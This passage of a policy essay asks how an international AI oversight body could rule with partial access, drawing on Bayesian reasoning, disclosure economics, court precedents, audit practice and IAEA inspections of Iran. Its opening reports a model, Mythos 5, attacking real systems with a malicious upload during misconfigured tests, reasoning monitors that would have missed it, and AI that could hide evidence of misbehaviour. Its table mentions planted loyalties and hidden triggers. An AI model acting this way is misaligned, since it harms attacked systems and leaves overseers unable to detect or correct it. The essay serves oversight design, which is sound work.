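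METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can tell which from ordinary testing before release, because telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, in which case even a company's logs may be incomplete.

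No outsider will have more access to a model than its developer, so Anthropic's review of its own incidents is a good guide to what full access can miss. The review covered cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, including the malicious upload by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no proper solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

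Anthropic also had trouble finding the incidents in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found a fourth only in August, when it was collecting material for METR and noticed some transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside request led the company to evidence it already had, which is a reason to value outsiders even when they see less than the staff do.

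Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which they had repeatedly written. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. A body with only the transcripts might well have accepted the July explanation.

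Even so, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training data. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated.

### What could the body establish without each kind of evidence?

The models in the planted-flaw experiments learned one bad behaviour from data designed to teach it. A flaw that develops by accident during a large training run may be easier or harder to find. The experiments also tested only access to the model and its training records. For access to internal safety evidence, there are real incidents but no controlled comparison, and the best evidence on access to intelligence comes from nuclear inspection.

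| If the body lacked | It could still establish | It would probably miss | How firm the support is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, beyond questions and answers | Abilities and flaws that show up readily, and what the company's records report | Hidden abilities, narrow triggers, and why an incident happened | Fairly firm that black-box audits miss planted flaws. Retraining has the best results for hidden abilities, but in one small game. The gain from reading internals is uncertain |
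| Training records | What the model does in tests, and much of what it can do after retraining | Planted loyalties, and whether a penalty had made the written reasoning unreliable | Moderate. One experiment on small models found planted data, the 2025 audit fits, and screened data can still cause harm |
| Internal safety evidence | How the model behaves in the body's own tests | Behaviour in real work, failed monitoring, and incidents that tests did not anticipate | Moderate. Serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but no controlled experiment |
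| Government intelligence | The condition of declared models at cooperating companies | Secret training, and clues about who might have tampered with a model | Strong by analogy with undeclared nuclear sites. For tampering, only a hint from one small experiment |

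## What is a decision made without full access worth?

An international body would rarely have all the evidence it wanted and would often have to rule anyway. The value of its ruling would depend mostly on how likely the body was to find a problem if one existed.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that before any testing, the body thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Its test wrongly fails 10% of safe models. With good access, the test catches 90% of dangerous models, and with poor access it catches only 40%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed:

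P(dangerous | passed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of danger before the test, d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. With good access, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 4.5%. With poor access, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.63), or about 22%. The company could announce that its model had passed in both cases.

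These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows p for a real frontier model. The best evidence on d comes from experiments with planted flaws, in which auditors limited to questions and answers often caught fewer than half of the flaws.

Poor access weakens the evidence from a failed test less than the evidence from a passed one. A model that fails the good test has a 79% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails the poor test still has a 63% chance. A body with limited access could therefore have good grounds to stop a training run but much weaker grounds to clear one.

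Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one. If it is 20 times as harmful, the body should approve only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The model that passed the good test just qualifies. If the ratio is 3, both models qualify, and if it is 100, neither does. Two experts can therefore read the same test report and disagree about the ruling because they disagree about the harm, and more access won't settle that disagreement.

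### What a refusal adds

Suppose a company whose model has a 30% chance of being dangerous refuses to give full access. If developers of dangerous models refuse 60% of the time and developers of safe ones 20% of the time, the refusal raises that chance to about 56%. If both refuse equally often because they all fear theft, the chance stays at 30%. From the same starting chance, the effect of a refusal depends only on the ratio between the two refusal rates. With the first pair of rates, agreeing to give access would lower the chance to about 18%.

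The table combines these rates with the two tests. The last column shows how many times worse a wrong approval can be than a wrong refusal before the body should refuse approval.

| What has happened | Chance the model is dangerous | Approve only if a wrong approval is less than this many times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 2.3 |
| The company agrees to full access and the model passes the good test | 2.3% | 42 |
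| The company refuses for security reasons that apply equally to safe models, and the model passes the poor test | 22% | 3.5 |
| The company refuses, dangerous developers refuse three times as often, and the model passes the poor test | 46% | 1.2 |

The last two companies have supplied identical test results, so the whole gap between 22% and 46% comes from how the body interprets the refusal. The body can make a refusal more or less informative by choosing what to ask for. Nearly every company would refuse to hand over a copy of its weights, so a refusal might come from 80% of dangerous developers and 70% of safe ones, which raises the chance that a developer is dangerous only to 33%. Refusing a narrower request, such as one to read test reports in the company's own offices, would be stronger evidence of danger.

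Inspectors can infer less about a model from a refusal that the company did not choose. While the US directive of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not have opened Mythos 5 to foreign inspectors without a licence, whatever the model was like. At most, such a ban suggests that the government thinks a model is powerful.

The rates would also change once companies knew how the body used them. The developer of a dangerous model might agree to full access if it expected the model to pass, which would make agreement less reassuring than the table shows.

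### Why honest companies should speak up, and why they may not

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. The sellers may keep quiet but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom showed that buyers should assume the worst about any seller who keeps quiet, so nearly all sellers will disclose.

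Suppose five AI developers know that their models have a 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75% chance of being dangerous. If all five are silent, the body assumes that each model has the average risk, 30%. The three safest developers therefore gain by proving that their risk is lower. The average of the remaining two is 57.5%, so the 40% developer gains by proving its risk too. The body then knows that the developer still silent has the most dangerous model.

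The result depends on disclosure being free, and for AI companies it isn't. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that when disclosure is costly, sellers of middling quality stay silent too. Suppose opening its files harms a developer as much as being thought 20 percentage points more dangerous. The three safest developers still disclose, but the 40% developer stays silent alongside the most dangerous one because disclosing would make it look only 17.5 points safer. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, all five can stay silent, because even the safest would look only 25 points safer by disclosing.

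Inspections on company premises and tests in secure enclaves would lower that cost, so more developers should speak up.

Outsiders must also know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that sellers can stay silent when outsiders aren't sure. From outside, a company that never tested a model for some danger looks the same as one that tested, disliked the result and said nothing. Drawing an adverse inference from silence could then encourage companies not to test. The body could prevent this by specifying which tests a developer must run, so that having no results would itself be a breach. It can do less about developers who are honestly mistaken, as Google could have been about its accidental training penalty.

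Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of what is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could reveal or hide it, and the other had to guess it. The first player, who earned more when the guess was high, tended to hide low numbers, and the second guessed too high when the number was hidden. An international panel would be more sophisticated than these players, but its members would also face diplomatic pressure to be polite about missing files.

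### How courts treat missing evidence

In October 1946, mines damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain sued Albania at the International Court of Justice but couldn't show who had laid the mines. The court ruled in 1949 that when a state has exclusive control of its territory, a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Control alone did not prove that Albania knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. Naval experts whom the court sent to the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying, and the court held Albania responsible.

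Britain also withheld evidence in the same case. It refused to produce certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' actual conduct showed, about which they had plenty of evidence. An AI body that suspected secret training at a closed site would often lack direct evidence, as Britain did against Albania. It would need indirect evidence comparable to that of the lookouts, such as chip deliveries or unexplained electricity use.

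Fifty years later, the World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt more directly with refusals to provide information. Brazil complained that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of the financing behind one sale to an American airline. Canada did not supply them, although the panel had drawn up special procedures for confidential business information. The panel declined to infer that the missing details would have hurt Canada's case. In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that panels may draw adverse inferences when they don't. It described these inferences as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not as a punishment. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it let the panel's decision stand because the panel had not made a legal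 error.

Canada withheld the evidence and still won on that point. If an AI agreement only permits an adverse inference, a cautious panel may never draw one. The agreement could instead require the panel to draw the inference unless the refusing party gives a reason that a neutral reviewer accepts.

Both courts were judging accusations, and an accuser normally has to prove its case. But a company that wants to start a training run is asking for permission. When a manufacturer withholds its trials, drug regulators can decline to approve the medicine without inferring that it is poisonous. The body would therefore need adverse inferences mainly when it accuses a state of cheating or considers stopping something already under way.

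### How auditors report what they could not check

Financial auditors have standard wording for gaps in their evidence. An auditor who can't check one important item gives a qualified opinion, vouching for the accounts "except for" the possible effects of that item. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. An adverse opinion is for cases where the auditor has the evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong. If managers caused the gap, the auditor must, under international standards, ask them to remove the restriction, inform the board if they refuse, and in serious cases resign.

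An AI body could adopt the same scheme. If it had tested a model thoroughly but couldn't search the training data for planted loyalties, it could clear the model except on that point. Missing incident reports and logs are more serious, because they might contradict any of the body's other findings. In that case, the body should usually issue a disclaimer.

The effect of a disclaimer depends on who acts on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it for lack of evidence, so the company has to give the auditor the access it needs. The US Defense Department received a disclaimer on every annual audit from its first in 2018 to at least 2024, but Congress kept funding it.

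### What the IAEA can still conclude about Iran

The kind of conclusion the IAEA reaches about a state depends on what the state lets it see. If the state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency has finished a wide-ranging evaluation, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. For a state with only the older agreement, the agency normally concludes that declared material remained in peaceful use, but reaches no conclusion as strong about undeclared material.

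The lowest grade is no conclusion. Thirteen states with very little nuclear material still have an old protocol that suspends the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains in a footnote that the agency can no longer draw a conclusion for them, two decades after its Board authorised a replacement for the protocol. The lack of a conclusion is not an accusation against any of them.

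Iran is a much harder case. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could make as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. They have not done so since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. An agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections lasted ten weeks.

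The agency has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors confirm that the material they last measured is still there. The IAEA (2025) warned in November that the longer the material went unverified, the greater the risk that the agency could give no assurance. In June 2026, it reported that it could provide no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

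That month the United States and Iran signed an interim deal, and Rafael Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen" (ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026)). The fighting resumed within weeks and the bombed sites stayed closed. In September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though Russia and China can veto sanctions there. The Board had found Iran in breach 15 months earlier but, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026), put off the report to give Iran more time.

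Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 strikes. By mid-November, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the agency saw no technical reason to stay away (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites until it condemned the attacks. He called the suspension a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy (Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026)).

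Iran's refusal of access may not mean that it is building a bomb. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argues that the attacks made safe access impossible, that international law excuses a state from obligations it can't perform, and that the agency itself stopped inspecting first. A peaceful Iran would also have a reason to hide its uranium from countries that might bomb it again.

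Danger to inspectors can't be the whole explanation, though. The June report lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not affect, and the agency had returned only to the three units at the Bushehr power plant. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026 and still let inspectors in at the start of June. But Bushehr burns low-enriched Russian fuel, so an inspection there reveals little that would help an attacker or an investigator. Admitting inspectors only there is consistent with protecting the stockpile and with diverting it, so the refusal is weaker evidence of intent than a refusal in peacetime would be.

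Najafi's other argument is that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram". Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argued similarly in 2025 that the absence of evidence of diversion reaffirmed the programme's peaceful nature. This argument had some force then, at least for declared material, which inspectors were still measuring. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also found clear evidence of past violations in the agency's May 2025 report, but no evidence of a current illicit programme. Since the strikes, inspectors have had almost no chance of detecting a diversion at the closed sites, so d in the formula above is close to zero and the lack of a detection is worth almost nothing as evidence.

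Najafi insists that a finding of non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach. In June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared sites. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", which requires no proof of diversion. An AI agreement could use similar wording to let the body act when it cannot verify compliance, without accusing anyone of a breach.

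Continuity of knowledge would probably decay faster with AI than with nuclear material. Suppose a model has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous after a thorough inspection, and each month of training that outsiders don't see adds a 2% chance that it becomes dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is then about 10% after three months and about 25% after a year. Inspectors who return to Iran could at least weigh the uranium they find, while those who return to an AI company could measure its computers but would have no way to count copies of a model.

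### Hold, decide or lend permission

If a company or its government won't open the files, the body could refuse to let training proceed until it does. If 30 of 100 developers have dangerous models, then at the earlier rates 18 of those 30 would refuse full access, as would 14 of the 70 safe developers. If the body gave all 32 the poor test instead, about 11 dangerous models and 13 safe ones would pass. Blocking training would therefore stop about 11 dangerous runs that the poor test would allow, and delay about 13 safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous run is much worse than a delay, which most supporters of a halt believe.

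The hold is easiest to justify before a run begins, because delay then destroys nothing. But it could last for years if neither side concedes, and the evidence might be lost in that time. The IAEA's 1968 rules, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), required states to keep nuclear records for at least two years. A company under a hold should have to preserve its logs and training records until the dispute ends.

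The body could instead rule on what it has and state the limits. This suits small updates, where a mistake matters less, and models with public weights, which outsiders can keep checking. With new frontier models, it gives developers of dangerous ones a reason to refuse access. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test with full access and a 60% chance of passing one without it, so its developer is six times as likely to pass by keeping inspectors out. Readers also forget caveats, and a company would surely quote the word "cleared" without the qualifications.

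A third option is permission that lapses unless new evidence arrives. The United States used this kind of threat against Chinese secrecy. For more than a decade, China had kept American inspectors from the working papers of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 US law, these companies would lose their place on American exchanges after three years without inspections, a limit Congress later cut to two. In August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement. Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the American audit regulator announced that it had gained complete access for the first time.

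The threat worked partly because the companies badly wanted American investors, and partly because it would take effect unless access improved, whereas the IAEA's Board needed a majority to report Iran and repeatedly put off doing so. But two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including the oil company PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. An AI permission that lapsed without access might similarly open up ordinary companies while the most sensitive projects moved into military programmes that inspectors could not enter.

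The body might allow a training run for perhaps three months, up to a fixed amount of computing power. The permission would list the evidence the developer must supply before the next stage, and the run would stop if the developer did not supply it. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon, and the body could likewise set shorter periods for faster or riskier training.

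Regulators often fail to enforce such deadlines. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some medicines early on condition that the makers finish further trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that about a third of the drugs with unfinished trials had at least one that was late. Stopping training also doesn't delete the weights from the last stage. The body should therefore approve a stage only if it would accept the resulting model without ever receiving another document.

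### Could a rival keep the halt going?

A strict rule is open to abuse if the halt ends only when the body has seen everyone's files. Suppose American companies are ahead and willing to open up, and China is behind. China would gain from every month of delay, and could cause delays by claiming to have lost documents or arguing about inspectors' visas. The United States could do the same if it were behind.

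The agreement could make each party's missing files count only against that party. An American company that gave full access would get a ruling on its own evidence, and a Chinese company that withheld its records would have to keep its training halted. Intelligence about secret training is a harder case, because the Americans might not want a ruling on their model alone if they couldn't tell what China was doing. After a deadline of perhaps 60 days, the body could report that it couldn't verify China's compliance, and the halt would no longer bind the side that had cooperated. The body would have to write the requests for evidence. Otherwise, a government could demand files that no rival would release and use the refusal to justify resuming training.

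This removes the veto but doesn't preserve the halt, because if one side resumed training, the other probably would too. Someone who thinks the next generation of models is very likely to be catastrophic should therefore prefer the strict rule, even if a rival prolongs the halt in bad faith, because training would still be stopped. The case for the deadline depends on believing that some training will be safe enough to allow and that companies and governments will leave an agreement they see as rigged.

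### Does a lenient rule reward secrecy?

A company has little reason to open its files if it gets the same permission either way. The body could change this by permitting less when it sees less. A company that only let the body query its model might be allowed a training run no larger than its last one, and have to reapply after a month. A company that opened its model's internals, training records and logs could get a larger run and a longer period. Every developer, including one with a mediocre model, would then gain something by opening up further.

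A company whose government forbids access would complain that the smaller permission punishes it for its government's decision. The body could accept that the company is blameless and still offer only that permission, because the risk from a model it can't examine is the same whoever blocked access. The company would then have a reason to press its government for an exemption.
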